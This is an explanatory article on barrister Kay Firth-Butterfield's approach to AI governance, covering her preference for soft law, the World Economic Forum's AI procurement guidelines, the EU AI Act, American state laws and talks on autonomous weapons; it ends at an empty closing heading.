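# Kay Firth-Butterfield on International AI Governance

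## Who is Kay Firth-Butterfield, and why does she think AI needs international governance?

Kay Firth-Butterfield is an English barrister and former part-time judge who has worked on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014. AI governance is everything that guides how people build and use AI, from shared norms and company practice to binding law. From 2017 to 2023 she led the AI work of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss foundation that holds the annual Davos meeting of business and government leaders. She now runs a consultancy, Good Tech Advisory, and speaks and writes on how companies and countries should use AI.

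Her view that governments should work out much of this steering together dates from a time when few had a national plan for AI. In April 2019, only 33 of the 193 UN member states had a unified one, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum's AI head on how to protect human rights* (2019).

### Career

Firth-Butterfield calls herself a human rights lawyer by background. The Financial Remedies Journal's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* (2024) lists her as a former family law barrister, and both can be true because many barristers practise in more than one field. In England she had a trial period as a judge, decided she did not want to end her career as one, and moved to Austin, Texas, to teach. In 2011 she read a TIME cover story which forecast that by 2045 machine intelligence would be about a billion times the sum of all human intelligence. Stacey Ingram Kaleh recounts in a magazine profile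 that Firth-Butterfield was writing a book on human rights and devoted a chapter to how people and such machines would interact.

On a ten-hour flight from Heathrow to Austin in 2014, Firth-Butterfield happened to talk with the chief executive of Lucid, an AI company, who was worried about what his business was making. He offered her a job before they landed. Her task, according to The Daily Texan, a student newspaper, was to set up an ethics advisory panel. She describes herself as the world's first chief AI ethics officer; the privacy professionals' association IAPP says "first-known" in its 2025 profile, *People, planet the golden thread for AI governance pioneer Kay Firth-Butterfield*.

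From 2015 she was also vice-chair of an initiative on ethical design at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that writes many technical standards. She was in the group that met at Asilomar, California, and drew up voluntary principles for AI. Neither effort produced anything a court could enforce. She had trained in law, but by the time she joined the Forum, her practical experience of governing AI was in advisory panels and voluntary principles, which probably shaped what she tried next.

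The Forum suited that approach because it cannot make law, but it can bring ministers and executives together and give them a template to take home. Member companies supply most of its money, and it also takes grants for particular projects. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $500,000 to its Global AI Action Alliance, according to ETCentric's *World Economic Forum Introduces Global AI Action Alliance*. When the journalist Will Knight reported on the Forum's new AI council in May 2019, Firth-Butterfield, who worked for the Forum, told him that its role was that of "an impartial international organization". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI, co-chaired the council. Companies with a stake in the rules therefore helped to fund the Forum and run the discussion, though this does not prove that anyone biased the council's work towards business.

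She left in April 2023, after five and a half years, according to a profile in TIME. Good Tech Advisory started the same year, and its clients include Fortune 500 companies, start-ups and charities. In January 2026 she told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that demand was strongest among companies working in countries where the rules are changing, patchy or missing (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Part of her income therefore depends on companies wanting help to govern themselves. She is also an associate barrister at Doughty Street Chambers in London and a senior research fellow at the University of Texas at Austin. The World Economic Forum's biography, *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, also lists her as a member of the advisory board of a UNESCO research centre on AI.

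### Governance "with a small 'g'"

In November 2020, Firth-Butterfield described her job on *Me, Myself, and AI*, a podcast from MIT Sloan Management Review. She said she worked on governance "very much with a small 'g'", by which she meant everything from norms to regulation. She added that she and her colleagues thought AI was less susceptible to regulation than to gentler methods such as norms.

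In another podcast, McKinsey's *Why governments need an AI strategy*, she said that by governance she meant agile ways of helping the technology do good while limiting its harms, not regulation. Taken literally, this conflicts with the definition she gave MIT Sloan, which includes regulation. Most likely, she was describing her team's work to McKinsey and the whole field to MIT Sloan. An earlier interview, The Innovator's *Keeping An Eye On AI* (2018), supports the wider definition. In it she praised the Forum's method as the ideal way to create useful legislation in one country that others could then adopt. She always counted law as a part of governance, though at the Forum she worked mostly on other approaches.

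Soft law usually refers to standards, guidelines and codes that shape conduct but carry no legal penalties of their own. For example, the Forum wrote guidance on AI for company boards after Firth-Butterfield's team found that many directors were making decisions about a technology they did not understand, as she told Fortune (2019). Directors can ignore the guidance without breaking the law. Any influence it has comes from giving them questions to ask and giving everyone else a standard for judging the company.

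Agile governance is meant to be revised often so that it keeps pace with the technology. In the McKinsey interview, Firth-Butterfield gave the example of a project with the British government on how public bodies should buy AI. The two sides agreed on ten high-level principles, then began turning them into a workbook for procurement officials. She said that an Act of Parliament would have taken far longer, and that the technology changes almost as often as people think about it.

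A multistakeholder process is rule-making in which governments, companies, academics and civil society groups all take part. At the Forum, such a team would design a policy together, a partner government or company would try it out, and others could then copy what worked. This lets people who know the technology, people who will have to obey the rules and people whom the technology may harm see the draft before it is final. The weakness is that participants have unequal resources, so a large company can send staff to every meeting for two years while few charities can.

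### Her reasons for thinking globally

The most common argument for international rules is that AI products cross national borders, while each country's laws apply only within its own. *Global Minds, Local Governance*, a law review article, argues that one system can affect many jurisdictions at once, so no country can regulate it adequately alone. A contributor to Business and Industry extends the argument to the data that go into AI and to its side effects. Firth-Butterfield came closest to this argument in 2018, when she told The Innovator that good or bad AI designs would spread across the world as ordinary companies, such as banks and shops, began to use AI. Any claim that she fully accepts the cross-border argument is an inference from remarks like this. In 2018 she responded to the spread of designs by advising buyers that they could spread good design by setting standards for what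 they bought, and she did not mention treaties.

*Here's why the world must collaborate on tech governance* (2023), which the Forum published in January, went further, arguing that no one country or business could manage the digital transition alone. The Forum presents the article as its author's view alone, so it shows what the Forum was publishing in Firth-Butterfield's last months there but isn't evidence of her own opinion.

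She has been much more explicit about inequality. In the MIT Sloan interview, she said that AI talent, skills and jobs are "very skewed around the world", so people have to think globally about how AI is used on humanity's behalf. The TIME profile of February 2024 put the number of people without internet access at almost 3 billion and quoted her warning that the digital divide was widening between rich and poor countries and within them. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in January 2026, she put the number at 2.6 billion and wanted those people included in a conversation that had so far belonged to insiders at Davos. She said AI would affect every human being, including those who never use it.

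Data links access to governance. People who are not online leave little data for a model to learn from, and a system trained mostly on American or European records may serve a patient or a farmer in South Africa badly. This is why Firth-Butterfield was interested, in the VentureBeat interview, in what she called "indigenous data sets." The Forum was involved in one project to supply South African developers with local data and in another to build a data marketplace for smaller firms in India. All this is a good argument for money, training and a say in decisions, but a weaker one for common rules, because a shared safety standard would not connect anyone to the internet, and a standard drafted without the countries that have few AI specialists could even add to their costs.

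Cooperation also saves work. Firth-Butterfield told VentureBeat that the plan was to take what the Forum did with one country and scale it across the world; Britain would test the buying guidelines, and other governments might adopt similar ones. This would help a small ministry with no AI staff even if AI never crossed a border, just as a country might benefit from borrowing another's building code.

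By 2025 she was also asking who should decide whether to build superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. She told the IAPP that companies were pursuing it though the public had never said it wanted it, and she thought the choice belonged to the people and their elected governments. She did not say how governments with separate electorates would make that choice together. If AI affects everyone, as she says, one country's decision to go ahead affects people who had no vote in it, so her argument seems incomplete without some international body or agreement.

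### Do shared principles mean shared rules?

International governance depends on countries being able to agree on something. People had often asked Firth-Butterfield whose ethics she was talking about. In the MIT Sloan interview, she replied that her team had looked at the more than 190 sets of ethical principles for AI that existed at the time, from the Beijing AI Principles to the Asilomar ones, and found about ten themes common to all. She concluded that people care about these ten things wherever they live. The ones she named were safety and robustness, accountability, transparency, explainability, the interaction between humans and machines, and benefit to people.

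The conclusion goes further than the count supports. Her team examined documents, and the people who write such documents are not representative of humanity. If a few places hold most of the world's AI expertise, as she said in the same conversation, those places probably supplied many of the drafters too, and drafters read one another's work. Ten themes that recur in 190 related texts are therefore weaker evidence of what people everywhere care about than 190 independent consultations would be. They do show that a common vocabulary exists and that governments are willing to use it. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) says that accountability and transparency principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, have influenced policy in more than 70 countries.

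Firth-Butterfield has since described the common ground more narrowly. She told Eleanor Dallaway in *Kay Firth-Butterfield* (2025) that people's ethics differ, especially from region to region, but that the world agrees on putting safety and robustness first. She was explaining why she might have chosen a job title without the word "ethics", so this was hardly a formal retraction. But it leaves most of the ten themes open to dispute, including transparency. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, had raised the same difficulty with Knight in 2019, saying that cultures have different values, AI can encode values, and agreeing worldwide on which ones to encode would be hard. Civil rights groups in the United States, for example, were pressing for limits on face recognition, while Knight found little resistance to it in China.

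Her 2018 position allowed for this. She wanted countries and companies to apply "culturally relevant standards" to the AI they bought while a global norm emerged, and she thought nations at different stages of development needed different strategies. On that view, the shared principles are a starting point, and each country works out what they require. How much the principles settle depends on the case, and hiring is a useful example.

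An employer might use AI to score 1,000 job applications and reject 800 before any person has read them. Two governments that both endorse transparency could regulate this differently. In country A, the law requires the application form to say that AI will review it. Firth-Butterfield suggested this to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, arguing that people who know about the AI can then challenge its decision. In country B, each rejected applicant can also demand the reason. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI, proposed something close to this at the same hearing, but conceded that the reason the AI gave might not be accurate.

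The company that sells the software can comply with A's rule by writing one sentence. To comply with B's rule, it has to record what affected each applicant's score and test whether the explanation matches what the system did. A woman turned down in country A knows that software played a part, but not whether it lowered her score for a five-year career break. In country B she may learn that it did, and can argue that the practice disadvantages mothers.

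So far the two laws fit together, because a product built for B will also satisfy A. A seller can build to the stricter rule and sell the same product everywhere. Firth-Butterfield made a similar point when she told Dallaway that companies trading with Europe would have to comply with European law. But suppose that A also treats the scoring criteria as the seller's trade secret and forbids employers to disclose them. Then no single version is lawful in both countries, though each government can truthfully say that it supports transparency. A third country might follow another of Serban's proposals and give independent auditors full access to the model and its training data, but tell applicants nothing, and call that transparency too.

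To remove the conflict, the governments would have to agree on who receives an explanation, what it must contain and who checks it. The workbook that Firth-Butterfield's team was writing with British officials dealt with questions at about this level of detail, so it is better evidence for her approach than the count of principles. But it came out of one country's civil service, and a government that adopts it takes on Britain's answers as well as its questions, unless that government has the staff to write its own.

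## Why did she prefer standards to legislation, and how would they work?

Firth-Butterfield preferred standards because she thought people could write and revise them fast enough to keep up with AI, while laws would take too long. She also thought governments could give standards force by choosing to buy AI that met them. She made this argument in 2018, soon after joining the Forum. The Forum's guidelines for government purchases of AI show how it worked in practice.

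### The argument in 2018

She explained her view in a Business Insider interview, *This former judge is heading the World Economic Forum's approach to AI*, and in an article for the Forum's website, *To realise the full potential of AI, we must regulate it differently*. She wrote the article with Gordon Morrison, who by 2020 was a director of government affairs at the software company Splunk.

She appealed to speed in both pieces. She told Business Insider that AI was "running fast" and that governance had to run as fast. Standards, she said, were usually quicker to set than laws and more flexible. She and Morrison wrote that guidance should develop at the same rate as the technology. They also feared that well-meaning but inflexible rules would stifle innovation, so they proposed what they called "virtual" or "soft" regulation. Someone who thinks certain products should be slowed down could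 accept everything they say about speed and still want a law.

They also wanted guidance to fit each sector, because rules for medical systems might not suit shops or entertainment. That is a good reason to avoid one detailed rule for all AI, but legislators can write laws for a single sector, as they do for medicines. The case for standards therefore depends mostly on speed.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) supports her on this, finding that soft law on AI is more plentiful than hard law and has developed far more quickly, though many of the efforts overlap or compete. But standards can also be slow. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, those that can seriously affect safety or rights, in May 2023, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the expected date as the last quarter of 2026. The drafters are probably more careful because those standards have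 to support a binding law, and voluntary guidance may be quick partly because less depends on it.

A legislature can also take a middle route by passing a short law and letting an agency write and amend the details. Few governments have used it for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 governance instruments and found that only six were rules of this kind and that the jurisdictions relied mostly on soft law.

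The last step in her argument, as she told Business Insider, was that governments buy so much that their standards can influence how companies develop AI. Companies can ignore a code of conduct more easily than such a large customer. Public purchasing averages about 12% of GDP in OECD countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), a review of the buying guidelines.

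She accepted that governments would sometimes need formal regulation, most likely to protect the most vulnerable people, including children, disabled people and the elderly. Earlier in the interview she had described AI toys that might collect everything a child says from its first words to adulthood. This exception is wider than it looks, because a system that handles welfare claims or hospital appointments affects disabled and elderly people along with everyone else. But her examples of people who needed new law did not include black people, although she warned that loan software could repeat American lenders' discrimination against them.

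By 2021 she was describing voluntary frameworks partly as a stopgap. While chairing Scale AI's panel *Digital Transformation with Responsible AI* (2021), she asked which frameworks companies should use until governments had adopted regulations and lawyers had tested them. She also recalled that when she and the Indian government discussed exempting start-ups from responsible AI requirements because they lacked money, she had said absolutely not. These views make it easier to understand why she later welcomed the EU AI Act.

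### How the Forum wrote its buying guidelines

The project on buying AI, which the World Economic Forum says began in November 2018, followed the Forum's usual method of joint drafting, then trials, revision and release to other countries. The problem, according to the Forum's *Unlocking Public Sector Artificial Intelligence*, was that officials tended to delay buying AI or stay with a few suppliers they knew.

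Britain was the first partner country and agreed to send an official to the Forum's centre in San Francisco (Eurasia Review's *UK Partners With World Economic Forum To Develop First Artificial Intelligence Procurement*). The Forum had a version ready for Britain to test by September 2019 (Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines*). The finished toolkit came out in June 2020, after more than 150 people in government, universities, civil society and business had contributed. Officials had a draft to try after ten months, but the final version took nineteen, which is not obviously faster than a statute, since parliaments can pass urgent bills in weeks.

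The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) lists five lead authors: an official on loan from the British government's Office for AI, a consultant on loan from Deloitte, Morrison of Splunk, a project lead at the Forum and a student fellow from McGill University. Firth-Butterfield is not among them. She was responsible for the project as head of the Forum's AI team, but the wording cannot be treated as hers. At the launch she said that the team had turned guidelines into practical tools and tested them, but that this was only a start (World Economic Forum, 2020). In 2022 she co-signed the foreword to the review.

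Her team also produced the guidance for company boards. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that it was an online tool with long questionnaires for members of audit or risk committees. A version for senior executives was under way.

### What an official had to do

Suppose a welfare agency wants software to detect fraudulent claims. Under the buying guidelines, an official first considers whether AI is the right tool and assesses the risks. Fraud detection needs much more checking than a spam filter would, because poor data can lead the software to target vulnerable groups too often, and a false accusation can cost someone a lot of money. Someone with the authority to stop the project then decides whether it goes ahead.

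Next the official writes an invitation to bid, which describes the problem and leaves the choice of technology open so that newer firms can compete. The official should also define success and failure, list the laws that apply and disclose what is wrong with the agency's data. For example, if most of the records come from districts that inspectors have already targeted, bidders need to know that and explain how they would deal with it.

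A team with technical, legal and ethical expertise scores the bids. It can ask suppliers what data they used to train the system, what biases they know about and whether they would allow an independent audit. The contract should provide for staff training, access to the system's data and regular testing after the software goes live. It should also have open licensing terms, so that the agency is not stuck with one supplier.

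Officials aren't fined for skipping any of this, but once a requirement is in the contract, the supplier has to meet it, and the agency can sue a supplier that doesn't. This is the best reply to the objection that soft law has no force, though it depends on whether officials know what to ask for and check what they get.

Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, doubted that a generalist civil servant could do this. They spoke to officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, and had a Harvard research group look for ways to comply with the Forum's text while defeating its purpose. For instance, a supplier might claim that its model was too complex to explain, and the official might not know that a simpler one could be just as accurate. They also described software that predicts reoffending equally accurately for black and white people, but when it errs, rates black people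 as high risk and white people as low risk. A report on accuracy alone would hide this. They found few subjects missing from the checklists they studied, but compared these checklists to a pilot's, which makes flying safer but doesn't enable a non-pilot to fly.

### What came of the trials

In Britain, the business department and the Food Standards Agency used the guidelines in their purchasing. Dubai's electricity and water authority tried them on a proposal for a chatbot that would answer executives' questions about data. Bahrain published its own version, which the Government of Bahrain's *Artificial intelligence* page describes as developed with the Forum. The 2022 review also lists pilots in India and Brazil, but not in Colombia, where the Forum had planned a pilot in 2020.

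More is known about Brazil, where the Forum's local centre ran two pilots in 2021. São Paulo's metro wanted cameras and sensors to spot track faults, after failures had disrupted the journeys of about 460,000 passengers in four years. The centre adapted a Canadian risk assessment to Brazilian law, the first use of such an assessment in the country. The metro published the assessment and set up an independent board of specialists. At Hospital das Clínicas, a large public hospital, the pilot mostly involved preparing to use AI. Staff worked on connecting more than 60 computer systems and on protocols for anonymising health data.

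These changes in how two institutions worked are real, but they do not show that the guidelines led anyone to buy safer or fairer AI. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) says the British and Brazilian pilots validated the guidelines' efficacy. That seems too generous, since the Forum's own review said that "more evidence is needed" on whether public purchasing can push the market towards ethical AI. The review proposed measures of progress, such as the number of workshops, risk assessments and media reports, but none would show whether a system made fewer mistakes or treated people better.

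The review also found that purchasing power is limited because governments often build their own AI. American federal agencies had developed 84 AI tools in-house, or 53% of those that researchers counted in a study published in 2020. In Brazil, public bodies had built at least 33 of 44, and five more came from partnerships with universities and research institutes, leaving at most six from commercial suppliers. Agencies that now use large commercial models probably buy more than they did then, but small purchases can still fall outside the full purchasing process. Zick and colleagues describe a city where this happened with a contract for AI to analyse camera recordings of parking in a heavily policed neighbourhood.

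The guidelines had the best chance in Britain, but local councils there were still struggling to buy AI in 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found plenty of government guidance but no clear or consistent account of how councils should do it (Ames, 2024, in *Councils lack adequate support on AI, research finds*). The institute's lead researcher called for clearer guidelines and "enforceable redress" in *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI*. The Forum's method could supply clearer guidelines, but enforceable redress usually needs law.

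### Who writes the rules, and who enforces them?

Deloitte and Splunk both had people among the guidelines' lead authors, and both stood to gain from governments buying more AI. Google Cloud's head of AI policy was a contributor, and three of the document's four boxed examples feature Google's practices or products. Firth-Butterfield's method is prone to such conflicts of interest, because the companies that understand the technology often sell it.

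However, the text includes provisions that go against suppliers' interests, such as independent audits, open licences and public ownership of data. Companies also know where a rule would fail, which an official drafting alone might miss. The more likely harm is in the drafters' assumptions. For example, the guidelines assume that governments should adopt more AI, which a group led by welfare claimants might have begun by questioning.

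Enforcement is a more general weakness of soft law. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* describes a database of 634 soft law programmes for AI. About two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. The paper still favours soft law, and reports that it worked better when it had credible indirect enforcement and people saw it as legitimate. A purchasing contract is one way to provide that enforcement.

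Voluntary promises are weaker when no buyer requires them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that leading AI companies define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. When one of them weakens its standards, competitors have a reason to follow. Good intentions may not be enough either. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) argues that some measures need many companies to act together, which is harder when each is free to refuse. Voluntary commitments also depend on political continuity, according to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025). So do buying guidelines that a new minister can drop without a vote.

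One advantage of having no penalty is that more parties are willing to join. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) makes this point about international agreements and adds that non-binding ones give companies and civil society a larger role. For a government with no AI policy, a free template is better than waiting for a treaty. But wide participation is easy to get when nothing is enforced, so the number of countries that have tried a guideline is a poor measure of how many follow it.

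### What agile governance now requires

In 2018, agile governance mostly meant revising guidance as the technology changed. *Agile AI governance*, a January 2026 Forum article by Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant and Karla Yee Amezaga of the Forum, calls for much more. Firth-Butterfield had left the Forum almost three years earlier, and the argument is Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga's, not hers.

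Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that the most serious operational risks appear after an organisation starts using an AI system, as the system adapts or interacts with others. They want organisations to monitor systems continuously, with safeguards that adjust when behaviour changes, and governments to share tests and incident reports. A welfare agency that struggled to assess the fraud software once would then need staff or outside experts to monitor it every day. The 2020 guidelines already called for testing throughout a system's life, but Zick and colleagues noted that the guidelines set no schedule or measures for it.

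Company influence is visible here too, since one of the article's examples of good monitoring is Cognizant's own product. But the article also makes two recommendations that go well beyond voluntary guidance: governments should adopt regulation that adapts to the level of risk, and they should protect companies from punishment if they report problems early. That protection matters only if companies would otherwise face a penalty, so this version of agile governance depends on law.

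## What does she say about European law, American policy and international bodies?

Firth-Butterfield has welcomed the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. She thinks the lack of regulation in the United States makes things harder for companies, and she wants a new Geneva Convention to cover autonomous weapons. She appears to have said very little in public about what the UN, the OECD or UNESCO should do.

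### The EU AI Act

In her 2020 podcast with MIT Sloan Management Review, she said Europe would probably regulate some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition and AI in human resources. The European Commission proposed the AI Act later, in April 2021. She recommended the Forum's toolkits and workbooks for the many other uses she thought were not high-risk. She also said that regulation does not necessarily impede innovation, though in 2018 she had worried more about rules that would stifle it.

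In about May 2024 she discussed the finished law with Prove AI, a company that sells AI governance software. In *Navigating AI regulations with AI Leader Kay Firth-Butterfield*, Coolidge asked her what responsible AI meant under the Act, and she compared it to product law that requires seat belts in cars. She said the Act bans the riskiest uses, requires strict safety measures for others and sets lighter requirements for the rest. An employer using AI to hire people would need more safeguards than a company using it to save electricity.

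The tier depends mostly on what people do with a system. If an employer uses the same language model to write job advertisements and rank applicants, only the ranking is likely to count as high-risk. This fits her earlier view that rules for hospitals might not suit shops. The seat-belt comparison is less exact, because fairness in a hiring system isn't visible the way a seat belt is. The company has to assess risks, check its data, keep records and arrange for people to oversee the system, and it needs technical standards to know how much of this is enough.

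Those standards and the duties that rely on them have been slow to arrive. The Act became law in August 2024, and its bans applied from February 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes the EU as retreating because of industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth.

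### Will other countries copy it?

Coolidge also asked whether the Act would have the same global effect as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Firth-Butterfield thought it might, but was not sure. She said the GDPR spread both through companies, which had to prepare for it, and through countries that could not devote much effort to privacy and so adopted versions of it or borrowed sections.

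She said multinational companies would have to follow the AI Act if they did business with EU citizens. More precisely, the Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, whatever their customers' citizenship, and it can also cover foreign companies if people use a system's output there. A firm that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Berlin could therefore have duties under the Act even if all its staff and computers are in Texas.

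Building one product to the strictest rules and selling it everywhere probably works less well for AI than for data protection, because many of the AI Act's duties concern how customers use a system. A supplier can sell identical software in Berlin and Dallas, but the Dallas employer doesn't have to assign anyone to oversee it. The supplier can also keep a risky feature out of Europe.

Governments can easily copy a law's text, but then they need people to enforce it. Colorado's 2024 AI law is an early warning. Coolidge described it, alongside the EU's, as one of the first significant global precedents, and both laws put special duties on high-risk systems. Colorado repealed and replaced its law on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). One state's retreat doesn't settle the matter, but it makes her doubt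 look sensible.

Prove AI offers software for complying with such laws and Firth-Butterfield sells advice, so both had a commercial interest in the subject of the interview. The published version ended by advertising a webinar with her and Prove AI's chief executive. She predicted that demand for AI governance products would "skyrocket", and said that if it did not, something was very wrong with how companies assessed risk. That prediction calls for more caution than her description of the Act, or than her doubt about the Act's worldwide influence, which did not help either business.

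### American courts and American states

In January 2026 Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that there was "not any regulation to speak of, especially in the United States". But she was warning companies that people were increasingly ending up in court over AI-related negligence. She thought companies therefore needed to understand the risks and govern themselves, and that the lack of regulation made this harder. She said a company that used AI unwisely could fail, even if the makers of the largest models might be too big to fail.

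To win a negligence case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and harmed her as a result. If a clinic's AI leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes, nobody checks them and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the patient can sue without waiting for a law on AI. Her lawyer might use published guidance on checking AI output as evidence of what a reasonable clinic would have done. A lawsuit can therefore give some legal weight to the voluntary standards that Firth-Butterfield favours.

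But negligence law helps only after someone has been hurt, and the victim has to find out that AI was involved. It also fits many cases of unfair hiring poorly. When Firth-Butterfield told Dallaway about American employers facing lawsuits for using discriminatory hiring software, she was probably describing claims under anti-discrimination law, which regulates AI even if it never mentions AI.

Her remark about regulation was more accurate for Congress than for the states. The law firm Pillsbury cites an estimate that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills across nearly every state in 2024 and 2025. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, the Senate voted 99–1 against penalising states that passed them.

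President Trump has tried to stop the states by other means. He revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and published an AI Action Plan that July (Mayer Brown, 2025). In December 2025 he signed an order that lets the federal government challenge state AI laws in court or withhold money from the states. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, and Mondaq's *Trump issues executive order on AI seeking to curb state regulation* advised companies to assume that state rules would go ahead on schedule. Goodwin (2025) also doubted that the order would succeed, and noted that many state rules would take effect from January 2026, the month Firth-Butterfield's interview appeared.

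Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) set out the main duties in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Developers must tell their customers what a system is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data they trained it on. An organisation that uses the system must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Crosman (2026) writes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a bank that refuses a loan will have to show the customer all the data the AI used.

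This goes further than the notice on job application forms that Firth-Butterfield suggested in Britain. But people cannot sue under the law themselves, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system may get an explanation under the new law but still need to rely on an older law to win compensation.

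It is also unclear how strictly Colorado will enforce the law. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise was not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April and that enforcement was on hold in October.

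Colorado passed a law in 2024, and no version of it will take effect until more than two and a half years later, which partly supports Firth-Butterfield's old complaint that legislation is slow. But officials can evidently revise the details of a law quickly once the legislature has given them the power. The attorney general's office published draft rules in August 2026 and revised them by early October, with changes that even the Chamber called constructive.

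Other states are acting too. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law, but may not cover many systems because they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in official layoff notices whether AI was involved. Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits, so some companies there cannot rely on self-governance alone.

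Congress might still replace much of this. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Senate negotiators also wanted to override them, but with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In late September, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). Firth-Butterfield's description was therefore roughly right about federal law, but a company that applied it to the whole country would be badly prepared for January 2027.

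### A Geneva Convention for autonomous weapons

In the January 2026 interview with The Innovator, Firth-Butterfield said that "we're going to need a new Geneva Convention" because the current one does not cover autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. This seems to be her clearest call for a treaty on AI. She was describing a chapter of her book *Co-existing with AI*, and she did not say in the interview what the treaty should ban or who should enforce it.

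She overstated the gap slightly. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states agree that international humanitarian law, which includes the Geneva Conventions, applies to these weapons. An army that uses one must still distinguish between soldiers and civilians. But almost no binding rules deal specifically with autonomous weapons, and Russia and the United States argue that the existing law is enough. Yet it is hard to judge whether an attack will be lawful without knowing its target, and the people who launch such a weapon probably won't know whom or what it will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

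Her usual method would not work well here. A welfare agency buying software can write safeguards into the contract because it wants a product that does not accuse innocent people. An army may want the capability that other countries fear, and it will not give up an advantage just to follow a template. Each government needs some assurance that its rivals will accept the same limits, which is a good reason to prefer a treaty.

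The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hoped governments would begin negotiating one in November 2026, at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

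Under the consensus rule, one country can block an agreement that almost all the others want. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning landmines. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and several European countries have recently decided to leave it because they feel threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might still make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not give an army facing Russia the assurance it needs.

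### The UN, the OECD and UNESCO

Besides her advisory seat at the UNESCO research centre, Firth-Butterfield advises the Global Trust Challenge, a project of the OECD and the IEEE, according to her profile on the OECD's AI website. Neither position shows what powers she thinks these organisations should have. In the 2020 podcast she mentioned UNICEF, but only because it has an innovation lab. Any claim that she supports a particular UN plan would be a guess.

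The UN's newest AI bodies address one of her main concerns, that people in most countries have little say. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chair the 40-member panel. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before the first Dialogue was due to open in Geneva (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). All 193 member states can take part in the Dialogue, along with companies, academics and civil society groups (UN News, 2026).

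This is a new opportunity for many governments. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that existing international AI initiatives leave out 118 countries. But the Dialogue lasts only two days a year, has no new money from the UN's regular budget and does not negotiate treaties. Its second session is planned for May 2027. Camelli and de Mooij want the sessions to produce a "roadmap" with practical annexes, including minimum standards for how public bodies buy AI. The Forum's buying guidelines could help with those standards, although Camelli and de Mooij do not present the idea as hers.

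### Can countries coordinate before a crisis?

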